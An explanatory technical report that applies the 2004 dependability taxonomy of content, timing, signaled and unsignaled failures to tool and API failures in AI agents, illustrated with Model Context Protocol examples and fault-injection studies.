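# Classifying tool and API failures in AI agents: content or timing, signaled or unsignaled, consistent or inconsistent

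## When a tool output counts as a failure

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, reading files, booking flights and running code. It does this through tools, which are outside programs and APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program use another). These tools can fail. For example, a server might crash, a reply might take ten minutes, or a database might return last year's price.

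Engineers who study dependability, the question of when people can justifiably trust a computer system to do its job, classified failures like these long before language models existed. Their standard reference is the 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. Its definitions are meant to fit anything from a single logic gate to a network of computers with human operators, a range that includes the tools an agent calls.

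### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a structured request. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the request to the program that offers the tool, waits, and puts whatever comes back into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes its next words. A tool call is the request together with the result or error that comes back.

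Many agents make these calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents use tools on outside servers. When its maintainers released a new version in July 2026, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads give only a rough idea of how many agents use the protocol.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification that came with the release, contains an example. The harness first asks a server which tools it has. One entry in the reply is `get_weather`, described as "Get current weather information for a location". Its schema, a machine-readable list of permitted fields, requires one argument, a city name or zip code. Suppose a person asks the agent about New York. The model writes a call to `get_weather` with the location "New York", and the harness sends it. The server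 returns a short text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy, along with an `isError` flag set to false. The harness copies the text into the context, and the model writes its answer.

The tool output is the model's only information about the weather. If the server had read a broken thermometer, or the harness had pasted in the reply to an earlier call, the model would have received a sentence of the same form.

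### From fault to error to failure

In the vocabulary of 2004, a system is anything that interacts with other things, and it may consist of smaller systems. The service it delivers is its behavior as its users perceive it. A user is another system that receives the service, so it can be a program or a person. "Observer" is a better word for any recipient, because it avoids confusion with the person typing a question. The system delivers its service at the service interface. For tools, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, put that interface at the exchange of request and result between the agent and the MCP server.

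One system can both receive and deliver service. The harness receives service from the weather server and delivers service to the model, and the agent as a whole (model plus harness) delivers service to the person who asked.

Avižienis and colleagues define a system's function as "what the system is intended to do". Service is correct when it implements that function, and a service failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, since someone has to decide how far back to trace the causes.

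Suppose the weather server keeps recent readings in a cache, a temporary store, so that it doesn't have to query the weather station every time. A programmer has set the readings to expire after thirty hours when she meant thirty minutes. The wrong setting is the fault. It stays dormant until a reading is more than thirty minutes old. The server then holds an outdated temperature for New York, which is the error. If nobody asks about New York before the reading expires, the error causes no failure, and the 2004 paper stresses that many errors end this way. A failure occurs when a request arrives and the server returns yesterday's 72°F as today's weather.

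The same chain then repeats in the agent. The server's failure is an external fault for the agent because it comes from outside its boundary. The old temperature in the model's context is an error in the agent's state. If the model tells the person to leave her coat at home, the agent has failed too. But the agent might avoid this failure by comparing the reading with a second source, or the person might only have asked about rain. Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault does harm only if the system has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external fault through. Here the vulnerability could be a harness that never checks how old a reading is.

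A bad final answer is therefore poor evidence about which component failed. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) distinguishes three origins for the same visible symptom: the agent chose the wrong action, the outside tool failed, or the two interacted badly. Its taxonomy was built from 397 failure records in the literature and then applied to 1,196 episodes from GitHub.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed agent runs back to the earliest fault that mattered. They attributed 8 to faults in tool interfaces or the outside environment and 65 to wrong decisions and fabricated facts. A language model did the annotating, with no human agreement check. The runs came from question-answering and programming sandboxes, so the proportions may differ for agents that depend on live services.

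They also found, using a plain text search and no annotator, that in 26 of 58 runs of one agent system the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the run crashed. In 25 of those runs, the experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The filter had blocked the orchestrator's request, but in 21 of the 25 the human annotators whose labels came with the data blamed a different agent. Under the 2004 scheme, the rejection was an external fault for the agent system, and the vulnerability was that the script printed an answer after a crash. It is harder to say whether the provider itself failed, since a content filter exists to reject requests.

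### Four viewpoints on a failure

Once an output counts as a failure, Avižienis and colleagues describe it from four viewpoints.

| Viewpoint | Classes |
|---|---|
| Domain | **Content failure:** the information delivered is wrong. **Timing failure:** it arrives too early or too late. |
| Detectability | **Signaled failure:** the service detects the failure and warns its user. **Unsignaled failure:** the user gets no warning. |
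| Consistency | **Consistent failure:** all observers perceive the same incorrect service. **Inconsistent failure:** observers perceive it differently, and some may receive correct service. |
| Consequences | Levels of severity, from **minor** (the harm costs about as much as correct service is worth) to **catastrophic** (the harm costs vastly more). |

The table leaves out the cases in which content and timing are both wrong, such as a service that stops altogether.

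This report classifies failures by domain, detectability and consistency. Consequences are graded separately, by how much the failure matters in a given application. If a tool returns a day-old temperature, one person might go out without a coat. If an agent uses the same reading to decide whether to heat an orchard against frost, the harvest could be lost, even though the tool failed in the same way. The 2004 taxonomy therefore leaves the number of severity levels, their names and the acceptable probability of each to whoever builds the application, and it suggests criteria such as the length of an outage or the danger to human life.

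Keeping severity separate also lets a tester describe what a tool did without knowing what anyone used it for. Testers usually lack that knowledge when a tool is on a public server, where thousands of unrelated agents may call it.

The scheme took about 25 years to settle. In 1980 a technical committee of the IEEE Computer Society and a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing formed a joint committee on "Fundamental Concepts and Terminology". Seven position papers followed at a symposium in 1982, and the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie synthesized the ideas in 1985. In *Dependability*, Laprie (1992) offered definitions he hoped would be clear and widely acceptable, in English with translations into French, German, Italian and Japanese.

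The terms kept changing after that. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001) already used the four viewpoints but called detectability "controllability" and content failures "value failures". The 2004 paper, which added Carl Landwehr as fourth author, set the terms in the table. Most of the older terms in the engineering literature have a direct equivalent among them.

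### Why the written specification does not settle it

Failure is defined in terms of a system's function, and the functional specification that describes this function can be incomplete or wrong. Laprie's later set of slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, therefore says that a system can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification does not adequately describe its function. In the second case, a service does everything its documentation promises and still fails the people who rely on it. Avižienis and colleagues call the defect a specification fault. It may be an omission or a mistake in what the specification does contain, such as an unwarranted assumption.

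People may recognize a failure of this kind only afterwards, from its consequences, and they may disagree about whether it was one. The paper acknowledges that failures "can be subjective and disputable".

Judging agent tools only against their written specifications would excuse too many failures, because those specifications often cover so little. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool definition needs a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, but an output schema is optional. If there is one, the server must conform to it and the harness should check that it does, but the check covers only the form of the data. For example, the second weather tool in the MCP specification has an output schema that calls for a temperature in Celsius, a description of conditions and a humidity percentage. A temperature of 22.5 degrees would pass the check even if the reading were a day old.

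Under the protocol, a server's list of tools has a lifetime, five minutes in the published example, so that a harness can fetch the list again when it expires. A tool result may include the time its content was last modified, but this is optional. The weather reading in the `get_weather` example has neither a lifetime nor a modification time.

"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" (2004) describes a version of this problem in off-the-shelf components, whose specifications "may be incomplete or even incorrect". A public tool server is an off-the-shelf component that the agent's builder cannot inspect and its operator can change at any time.

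Researchers who have since applied the vocabulary to agents use different standards for failure. Wang and colleagues define a failure as a violation of the service specification, which suits their work because they can specify a goal, the conditions that must hold, the permitted actions and a budget for each task. Iannillo and colleagues, who inject faults into MCP calls to see how agents handle them, count any deviation from what the client, the part of the agent that communicates with the server, expects. Their examples include "an error instead of a result".

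Whether a tool failed can depend on whether it is judged by the client's expectations or by its function. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a tool that rejects a request because the departure date is in the past. The client wanted a result and got an error, so the tool failed by the client's expectations, taken literally, but it functioned correctly and the fault was in the model's call. The temperature example is difficult for a different reason, because the definition of `get_weather` never mentions a unit. A harness that assumes Celsius and receives 72 doesn't get what it expected, but one can blame either the harness for assuming Celsius or the definition for omitting the unit, so "disputable" seems about right.

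The function test works best for both cases, but it requires someone to say what the tool is for. As a running example, suppose an agent calls a search API named `search` to find the latest release of a software library. The current release is 4.2, which came out this morning. The first call returns a page that lists 4.1 as the latest, and the same query a minute later returns a page that lists 4.0. Both are stale answers, meaning they were once correct but no longer are, and neither comes with a warning.

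The cause in this example is ordinary. The API runs on several machines, each with its own copy of the search index, and the copies refresh at different times. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) suits this arrangement because it lets any request go to any instance of a server. The revision's announcement illustrates the new format with a call to a tool named `search`, but the call's only argument is the query "otters", so it can't ask for recent results. The documentation for the API in this example doesn't specify how fresh its results are.

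The API met its written specification, which was to return relevant pages. Its operator could add that a search engine is meant to find documents, that every index lags behind the web, and that anyone who needs the current release should check the library's own package registry. On that view, the service worked correctly and the fault lies in the agent's design, because its builder chose a source unsuited to the question.

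That defense has some merit. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence and note that the acceptance may be "only implicit, even unthinking". A builder who connects an agent to a search API without ever asking how old the results are has accepted a dependence in that way.

It is weaker against the disagreement between the two calls. Few people would define a search service's purpose so loosely that the same question, asked twice a minute apart, may get answers from different weeks with no indication of which is newer. An operator who intends this could say so in the tool's description, where the model would read it. Most of the dispute goes away if the builder and the tester write down the function they assume before they look at any output. Suppose they assume that results reflect the web as of some point in the last 24 hours. If one copy of the index refreshed last night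 and the other three weeks ago, then 4.1 is correct service and 4.0 is a failure. If they instead assume that the tool reports the release that is current at the moment of the call, both calls failed.

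## Content and timing: what is wrong with the output

Once the builder and the tester agree that the page listing version 4.0 is a failure, they can ask what was wrong with it. The page came back in under a second, in the right format, with the wrong version number. On the domain axis, which separates content failures from timing failures, this looks like a content failure. But the number was right three weeks earlier, so it could also be a timing failure.

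### Wrong content

The simplest content failure is a wrong number. For example, a currency tool returns 10.8 dollars to the euro instead of 1.08, promptly and in the expected format. Avižienis and colleagues also count text, graphics and sounds as content, so a translation tool that returns the wrong sentence has a content failure too.

A truncated list is also a content failure. If a calendar tool returns only the first three of Thursday's five meetings, each entry is correct but the list is incomplete, so checking the entries one at a time won't reveal the problem.

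Sometimes the information is accurate but answers a different request. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026), based on 833 fault threads from 473 GitHub repositories, includes replies with missing or mismatched identifiers. An MCP client sends an identifier with each request and uses it to match the reply. If a server swaps the identifiers on its replies to weather requests for New York and Boston, the person who asked about New York gets Boston's temperature. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar failure by redirecting some calls to a tool the agent hadn't chosen.

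### Early and late

Most timing failures are late responses. For example, a shop's payment agent has two seconds to get a fraud check before a sale goes through, but the check takes ten. The result is correct but arrives after the sale.

A tool response is late only relative to a deadline, and tool documentation rarely gives one, so researchers who inject delays have to pick a number. Zhang and Li's team delayed tool responses by about 15 seconds. Iannillo and colleagues chose 30 seconds, reasoning that healthy tools usually answer within a few. Either delay would annoy a person waiting at a screen, but neither would be a failure for an agent that compiles a report overnight.

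Early failures are rarer than late ones. For example, an agent asks a scheduling tool to send an announcement at nine o'clock, and the tool sends the correct text at eight.

The 2004 definition of a timing failure also covers how long the information lasts. If a file-sharing tool returns a download link that should work for an hour but expires after a minute, the tool has delivered the right information for too short a time.

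### Halts, silence and erratic service

When both content and timing are wrong, Avižienis and colleagues distinguish two classes of failure. In a halt, the service stops and its external state, the part users can perceive, becomes constant. In an erratic failure, the service keeps delivering output, but the output is irregular. They give "babbling" as an example.

Silence is a halt in which the service returns nothing. The harness connects to the weather server, sends its request and never gets a reply. A halted service can also keep repeating its last output. If the thermometer behind `get_weather` gets stuck, the tool may keep reporting 72°F at noon, at midnight and the next morning. Someone who asks once sees an ordinary wrong number, and only someone who asks repeatedly can see that the readings have stopped changing.

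Debugging output is a common cause of erratic service from MCP servers that run on the same machine as the agent. These servers send their messages through standard output, the channel where programs print text by default. If a programmer leaves in a debugging print statement, its output mixes with the messages, and the harness receives fragments that it can't parse and that vary from call to call. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* therefore recommends that servers keep diagnostic output off that channel.

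Engineers usually prefer silence to babbling, and they sometimes design systems that can fail only by going silent. A harness can deal with silence by setting a time limit. Babbling is worse because some of the garbage may look like a result.

### An older set of classes

By the early 1990s, engineers of distributed systems, in which programs on several machines work together, were using a different classification with four main classes. An omission failure occurs when a server doesn't respond to a request. A crash failure occurs when, after a first omission, the server responds to nothing more until someone restarts it. A timing failure is a correct response that comes earlier or later than specified. A response failure is an incorrect response.

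Response failures include wrong changes of state as well as wrong values, which matters for agent tools. A booking tool might confirm a Friday flight but reserve a seat on Saturday. The confirmation looks correct, so the agent sees the mistake only if it looks up the booking later. The 2004 definition of a content failure concerns information delivered at the interface, so it fits the later lookup better than the original booking.

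Second, the older scheme separates a single missing reply from a service that has stopped. The 2004 domain axis has no class for one lost reply from a tool that answers the next call normally, so the loss could count as a very short silence or an extremely late response. Videla (2013), in *Failure modes in distributed systems*, takes the second view in his summary of the older classes. He divides failures into value failures and timing failures, and treats an omission as a reply that comes infinitely late. The choice affects how to read the data on agent tools, because dropped replies are more common there than slow ones.

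### Empty lists, partial pages and refusals

An agent asks a flight tool for direct flights from Oslo to Lima on Tuesday, and the tool returns an empty list. If there are no such flights, the empty list is correct. If the tool lost its connection to one airline's database and left that airline out, the empty list is a content failure. The tool is not silent in either case, since it delivered a well-formed reply on time.

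Researchers disagree about how to classify empty results. A grading rubric in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) counts an empty list or a "Not Found" as a tool execution failure if the agent can't recover from it, even though the tool ran successfully. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) defines a failed payload as content returned by a tool that lacks valid and usable data for the user's query, and lists empty content as an example.

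Both definitions suit experiments in which the answer exists and the tool should have found it. They would misclassify the Oslo flights if nobody flies that route. The tool often can't settle the question, because, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out, a search tool has no way to detect that it failed. It can report that it found nothing, but its index can't show whether there was something to find.

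Whether a partial page of results counts as a tool failure depends on the tool's documentation. The search tools in WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks for agents, return at most five results, and their descriptions state this limit. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that when a search returned five calendar events, models assumed there were no others and answered from an incomplete list. The tool worked as its builders intended, so the failure belongs to the agent, which should have narrowed its search and asked again. If the description had left out the limit, the same five events would be a content failure by the function test, because anyone asking for a week's meetings wants all of them.

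Other schemes classify partial results differently. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, groups truncated, partial and empty results with timeouts and errors under reliability, and puts wrong facts and wrong identifiers under correctness. That makes sense for someone who wants to know whether a tool ran to completion. On the domain axis, a list cut off after three entries is a content failure, like a wrong fact.

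Rate-limit refusals are the hardest of these cases to classify. Many APIs reject requests beyond a fixed number per minute with a message such as "too many requests, try again in 30 seconds". If the operator announced a limit of sixty requests a minute, rejecting the sixty-first is arguably correct service, just as a content filter is meant to reject certain requests. Avižienis and colleagues also allow for degraded modes, such as slow or limited service, which a specification can describe in advance. They call a drop into such a mode a partial failure.

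Suppose the builder counts the refusal as a failure because she assumed that the tool would always return results. The harness promptly received an error message instead of a result, so the content was wrong. If the harness waits 30 seconds, tries again and passes the result to the model, the model gets correct content late. If the API has a daily quota that won't reset until midnight, the failure is close to a halt.

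### Whether a stale answer is wrong or late

A stale answer can be classified as a content failure. A timing failure concerns when information reaches the interface, and the page listing version 4.0 arrived in under a second, but its content was wrong at that moment. A harness that has only the page can't tell an old version number from a misprint, and either one will lead the agent to install the wrong release.

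The argument for calling the stale page a timing failure is that it would have been correct if the API had delivered it three weeks earlier, whereas a misprint would be wrong whenever it was delivered. Operators also fix the two problems differently, by correcting the data for a misprint and by refreshing the copies more often for staleness.

The acceptable age of a result depends on the request and can't be determined from the content alone. *ToolCaching* (2026), which proposes storing tool results and reusing them for repeated requests, notes that an encyclopedia lookup may stay valid for weeks, while financial data or sensor readings may expire in seconds. A ten-minute-old copy can therefore be correct for an encyclopedia lookup but a failure for a sensor reading.

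The 2004 definition also gives some support for classifying stale output as a timing failure, because it includes the duration of the information. A control-room display that still shows noon's reading at midnight has delivered that reading for too long. The parallel is weaker for a tool that answers separate requests, because each reply is a new delivery.

*ChurnBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents answer questions about changing company data, automatically distinguishes stale answers from other wrong answers. It keeps a ledger of the true facts, separate from the data stores the agent queries. When an answer is wrong, the scoring procedure checks it against what was true when the agent in effect retrieved its facts. If the answer was right then, it counts as a freshness error; otherwise it was never correct. This works because the benchmark's builders control the ledger. Someone testing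 a public search API would need their own record of when each release came out.

A stale result can be a timing failure at one interface and a content failure at another. Suppose an API answers an agent's queries from copies of an index, and a refresh process is supposed to update each copy within 24 hours. The refresh process is a service, and each copy is its user. One copy receives no update for three weeks, which is a late timing failure at the interface between the refresh process and that copy. The copy therefore still holds an old version number, which the API returns to the agent. This is a content failure at the interface between the API and the agent. The API's operator may be able to observe both failures, but the agent's builder can observe only the second.

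Commercial search products also seem to return outdated content. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) examined how AI search agents read websites and found that OpenAI's service often quoted an old version of a page after fetching the new version during the same question. In one test this happened in about 60% of follow-up questions. The researchers' own web server received exactly one fetch per question, about three seconds in, whether the answer was old or new, so fetching the page didn't determine which version the service quoted.

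The researchers suggest that the tool answers from a stored copy while the fetch refreshes that copy. Web caches do this deliberately to save time. The outdated answers also involved fewer search calls and about a third fewer input tokens, as one would expect if no model had read the new page. The researchers couldn't look inside the tool, so this is a guess. If it is right, the new page was stored slightly too late to be used in the answer, and the user received outdated content. In a test where the website had recovered from an error, the outdated answers still reported the error.

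A failure's domain (content or timing) therefore depends on the interface where someone judges it. The description "the tool returned stale data" is incomplete unless we also know whose data went stale and who received it.

### How the domain changes along a chain

Most agent tools are chains of services, so a failure often crosses several interfaces before it reaches a model.

Suppose a price tool is a wrapper, a thin program around a database. The wrapper waits two seconds for the database, then returns the last price it stored if no answer has arrived. One afternoon the database is overloaded and takes nine seconds to return the current price. Between the database and the wrapper, this is a late timing failure with correct content. The wrapper stops waiting after two seconds and sends the agent yesterday's price, so at that interface the timing is fine and the content is wrong. The wrapper's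 builder may well have intended this, since a shop may prefer yesterday's price to none.

A content failure can also become a timing failure. Suppose an agent has 25 seconds to fetch a customer's record. The tool answers each request in four seconds, but a bug leaves out a closing bracket, so the harness can't parse the reply, which is a content failure. The harness waits two seconds and tries again, gets the same malformed reply, waits four seconds, and gets it a third time. It then starts an eight-second wait, and the deadline passes before it can send a fourth request. Whoever needed the record sees only that it didn't arrive in time.

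Older examples come from networks and clocks. Suppose a link garbles two bits of a message, and the next layer of software detects the damage and discards the message. The layer above then sees a missing message instead of a garbled one. If a clock stops, a server that uses it to date messages stamps them all with the same time, so the halt becomes wrong content. A halt also became wrong content in the crashed agent runs where a script printed an answer that no agent had written.

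A timing failure can also be hard to detect at the next interface. Zhang and colleagues added the same delay of about 15 seconds to individual tool calls and to delegations, in which one agent hands a task to another. Compared with a fault-free run of the same task, the median increase for tool calls was 15.0 seconds, while the measured difference for delegations ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower. A delegation includes all of the second agent's work, which varies so much from run to run that it can hide the delay.

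Whether a tool appears slow or silent also depends on the time limits along the chain. Iannillo and colleagues kept their injected delay at 30 seconds because the connection between agent and server timed out after 60. With a delay beyond that limit, the client would have seen no reply. A tool that needs 70 seconds is thus slow for a client that waits two minutes and silent for one that waits one minute, though in the second case it may still have carried out the request. The tool's operator may not know how long a client will wait.

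### What fault reports show about MCP servers

Iannillo and colleagues studied which of these failures people report in MCP servers and how they affect agents. Their test software, MCP-Injector, relays calls between an agent and a server and corrupts or withholds some of the replies. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they collected 1,774 active public MCP server repositories in September 2025 and gathered up to 200 recent issues and pull requests (bug reports and proposed code changes) from each.

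Filtering left 57,240 threads. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted them by failure mode and found no failure in 42,411. Two researchers labeled a sample of 117 threads by hand. The study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for the failure mode, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

MCP-Injector picks its faults using a set of weights, called the injection profile, which comes from the 13,824 threads with both a clear failure mode and a clear pattern of recurrence. Explicit errors, in which the server returns an error message instead of a result, make up 71.2% of the profile. Silent content failures, which include small mistakes, wrong values in a valid format, and replies of the wrong type, make up 19.1%. Timing failures, meaning delays and dropped replies, make up the remaining 9.7%.

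The experiment used 25 tasks, each with its own MCP server. Two models attempted every task in three agent frameworks, the software that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times under each of three conditions: without MCP-Injector, with MCP-Injector passing everything through unchanged, and with faults from the profile. That makes 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. Another model, GPT-4o mini, scored the results.

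The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23 when the researchers switched on the faults. Runs that crashed or timed out counted as zero, but these explain little of the fall. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score dropped from 8.26 to 3.53. In 55 of the 450 runs, no fault reached the agent, often because the agent made no tool call. Without those runs, the fall would be 67% instead of 60%.

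Some of this loss was unavoidable. Faults that recur on every later call make up 91.3% of the profile's weight, and an agent that needs live data from a permanently broken server can't get it. In one run, the agent reported that it couldn't query a Google Maps tool and offered to try another approach, which seems like a good response but scored zero on every measure. In another, the agent never called the unit-conversion tool, worked out every answer from memory, and scored 9.3 for task completion. So the scores show how much tool failures reduce task performance, but they're a poor guide to whether the agent handled the failure sensibly.

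The two models were gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, open-weight OpenAI models with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. Iannillo's team compared the share of its fault-free score that each model kept under faults, and found a difference of almost zero (−0.009, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37). The interval is wide enough that either model could have a moderate advantage.

The larger model finished 91.1% of its runs with faults, against 95.6% for the smaller model, but about half of that gap was already there without faults. When the larger model finished, its answers scored slightly higher, 3.68 against 3.26. The study's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is a fair summary for these two models, but the results don't justify applying it to much stronger models from other families, which the team didn't test.

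The choice of framework may have mattered more. Agents built with LangChain lost about 0.9 points less than those using the benchmark's own planning loop and about 0.8 points less than those using OpenAI's Agents SDK. The first difference was barely statistically significant, and the second was not. Agents using the planning loop also made more calls, so they encountered more faults. The team calls this evidence suggestive.

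In the logs, tools that kept returning corrupted words delivered an average of 7.5 faulty replies per run, compared with 4.2 for tools that kept returning errors. This is probably because the corrupted replies were marked as successes, so the agents had less reason to stop calling.

The profile's percentages are shares of reported failures, so they don't measure how often tools fail in operation. People file issues about persistent, reproducible problems, and the researchers acknowledge that this skews the profile, so they treat it as a stress test. The profile is probably also biased toward failures that people notice. Someone who gets yesterday's temperature with no error message may never learn that it is out of date. The real share of silent content failures could therefore be well above 19.1%, though the data don't show by how much.

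The injected content failures are also cruder than many real ones. MCP-Injector makes an output incorrect by replacing about a third of its words with random values of the same type. It doesn't truncate replies, omit part of a result, or return stale answers, which look intact.

### Checking the study's classes against the 2004 definitions

Iannillo and colleagues cite the 2004 paper for their two classes, content and timing, but the classes don't quite match its definitions. The mismatch affects most of the profile. The shares below are the study's counts divided by 13,824.

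| Failure mode in the study | Share of profile | Class in the study | Class under the 2004 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 71.2% | Content | Signaled failure; its domain depends on the interface |
| Incorrect output | 13.7% | Content | Content |
| Invalid output | 4.0% | Content | Content |
| Minor mistake | 1.4% | Content | Content |
| Silent drop | 8.2% | Timing | Halt (silence), if it persists |
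| Delayed response | 1.5% | Timing | Late timing |

Explicit errors fit awkwardly under content because "explicit error" describes how the failure was announced, which is a matter of detectability, while the other three content modes describe what was wrong with the information. Classifying explicit errors as content failures is defensible if one looks only at the interface between agent and server, where the agent expected, for example, a temperature and received an error message.

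Content failures make up 90.3% of the profile when all four are combined, but in most of these reports the server signaled that it had failed and returned no information about the task, rather than returning wrong information. An error message can also result from any kind of failure upstream. For example, "the database took too long" indicates a timing failure, and "connection refused" may indicate a halt.

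Zhang and colleagues instead group explicit tool errors with timeouts between agents as availability failures. They class delays that end in a valid response as performance faults, and put corrupted output in a separate group of data and policy faults. This separates error messages from wrong values, but it also sorts partly by signal, since both availability failures are explicit. It would be cleaner to give each failure two labels, one for content or timing and one for whether it is signaled. An error message that arrives promptly in place of a result would then be both a content failure at the agent's interface and a signaled failure, and a tester could count it under either label.

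MCP-Injector simulates a silent drop by suspending the call indefinitely, so no result ever arrives. Iannillo and colleagues explicitly count results that never arrive as timing failures, and Videla's infinitely late reply is a precedent for this. Under the 2004 definitions, however, a service that delivers nothing has halted, and both its content and its timing are wrong. "Halt" is a good description of 963 of the profile's 1,134 silent drops, which recur on every call until someone repairs the server. The other 171 are intermittent and closer to the older class of omissions.

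Whether a tool can reply late affects how the harness should handle retries. If a tool either answers within ten seconds or never answers, the harness can wait ten seconds and send the request again, because no reply to the first request will arrive after that. If the tool can be late, the harness also needs a way to recognize a delayed reply to the first request, so that it doesn't treat that reply as the answer to a later one. MCP's request identifiers make this possible if the server returns them correctly.

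Separating the two modes also shows that the experiment provides little evidence about slow tools. Delays are only 1.5% of the profile, so MCP-Injector would have drawn a delay as the first fault in about six or seven of the 450 runs with faults. Errors, wrong content and silence caused almost all of the fall from 8.08 to 3.23.

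## Signaled and unsignaled: how a tool reports its own failure

Explicit errors are the most common kind of failure in MCP bug reports. For an error to be explicit, the service must detect the failure and a warning must reach whoever receives the service. If either step goes wrong, the failure is unsignaled for that recipient, even if a warning was issued.

### How detection goes wrong

Signals come from what Avižienis and colleagues call detecting mechanisms, which check whether the service a system delivers is correct. For example, before each reply, the weather server could compare the time of the reading with its own clock and return an error if the reading is more than thirty minutes old. The 2004 paper calls an error detected if a message or signal indicates it, and latent if it is present but undetected.

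A mechanism that detects failures can fail by missing a failure or by raising a false alarm. If the weather server's clock is 40 minutes slow, an hour-old reading looks 20 minutes old, and the server returns it without a warning. If the clock is 40 minutes fast, a one-minute-old reading looks 41 minutes old, and the server returns an error instead of the correct temperature.

| | The service is correct | The service has failed |
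|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | False alarm | Signaled failure |
| **No warning** | Normal operation | Unsignaled failure |

A stricter check usually catches more bad results but also rejects more good ones. If a weather station reports every ten minutes and the server rejects any reading older than five minutes, it will catch more outdated readings but will also reject good ones about half the time.

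A tool can raise a false alarm even if its code contains no explicit check. According to *Errors*, a page in the documentation for Model Context Protocol's TypeScript developer kit, the kit catches any exception a tool's code throws and converts it into an error result. Suppose a booking tool reserves a meeting room and then throws an exception because it can't write to its log file. The agent receives an error although the reservation exists, and if it tries again, it may reserve a second room.

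### Degraded modes

A service can also warn its users that it has entered a degraded mode, which may range from slightly lower quality to emergency service or a safe shutdown.

The flight tool that lost its connection to one airline's database could use such a warning, returning the flights it found with a note that the list leaves out that airline. The agent could then look up that airline separately, or at least tell the person that the list is incomplete. A price tool might fall back on yesterday's price when its database is slow. This is a degraded mode if the tool labels the price with yesterday's date, and an unsignaled content failure if it doesn't.

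MCP's error flag, `isError`, doesn't fit these cases well because it is either true or false. If the flight tool sets it to false, the harness gets no sign that the list is incomplete, but if the tool sets it to true, the model may discard usable flights and try again. So the tool's author has to put the notice in the result, as a sentence or a field such as `missing_airlines`.

A required field in the output schema is the safer place for a failure notice, since the harness can check that the field is present. But some harnesses may pass only the text of a result to the model, so the text should include the notice too. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that tools returning structured data also return it as text, for compatibility with older software.

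### From the server to the model

Suppose `get_weather` is a wrapper around a national weather service's web API. A warning from that API passes through the wrapper and the harness before it reaches the model, and it changes form along the way.

The weather service and the wrapper communicate over HTTP, the protocol of the web, in which every response has a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success, 429 for too many requests and 503 for service unavailable. An overloaded weather service might send a 503, which the wrapper's code can read. The model sees this status only if the wrapper's author chose to pass it on.

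MCP can report an error in two ways. A protocol error replaces the result and is meant for problems with the request itself, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and for server errors. A tool execution error is an ordinary result with `isError` set to true, and it covers API failures, invalid inputs and violations of business rules. The 503 is an API failure, so the wrapper should return a tool execution error with text such as "The weather service is overloaded. Try again in a minute."

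The choice between a tool execution error and a protocol error affects whether the model sees the failure. Under the specification, harnesses should give tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself. They may also give it protocol errors, though these are less likely to lead to a recovery. The TypeScript documentation, however, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". Agent builders should therefore test what their harness does with each kind.

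The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have moved input validation errors from protocol errors to tool execution errors. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, the accepted proposal for this change, argued that a model can fix a badly formatted argument if it receives the error message. Under the old classification, the model might not have received that message.

When the model does receive an error, it has only the error text to work with. In the documentation's example, a model requests a note called "drafts", which doesn't exist. The tool returns an error stating that there is no such note and that the only known one is "welcome", so the model can request that instead. If the code throws an exception, the exception's message becomes the error text. A message like "fetch failed" signals the failure, but it doesn't help the model choose between retrying and giving up.

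Monitoring software can also miss tool execution errors. In Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which specifies how calls travel over the web, a normal response to a tool call arrives with status 200. A tool execution error is technically a successful response, so it also arrives with a 200. A dashboard that counts only HTTP status codes would show no problem, even if every call to the tool returned an error to the model.

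The reverse happens when a tool puts error text into a result that it marks as successful. Some web APIs answer with status 200 and a body such as "error: daily quota exceeded". A wrapper that checks only the status code will pass this along with `isError` set to false. The model receives the error message, so the failure is signaled to it but not to the harness, which counts a success and doesn't retry.

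### Signals about age

HTTP headers help a recipient judge how old a response is. `Date` gives the time the response originated. `Age`, which caches add, estimates how many seconds have passed since the original server generated the response or last confirmed it. A price that has been in a cache for nine hours arrives with an `Age` of about 32,400. A wrapper that reads only the response body drops this information.

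These fields describe the response, which may be newer than the data in it. The weather server whose cache kept readings for thirty hours wrote a new response for every request, so each response would have a `Date` correct to the second and no `Age`, even though the temperature in it was a day old. Only the server could have reported the age of the reading.

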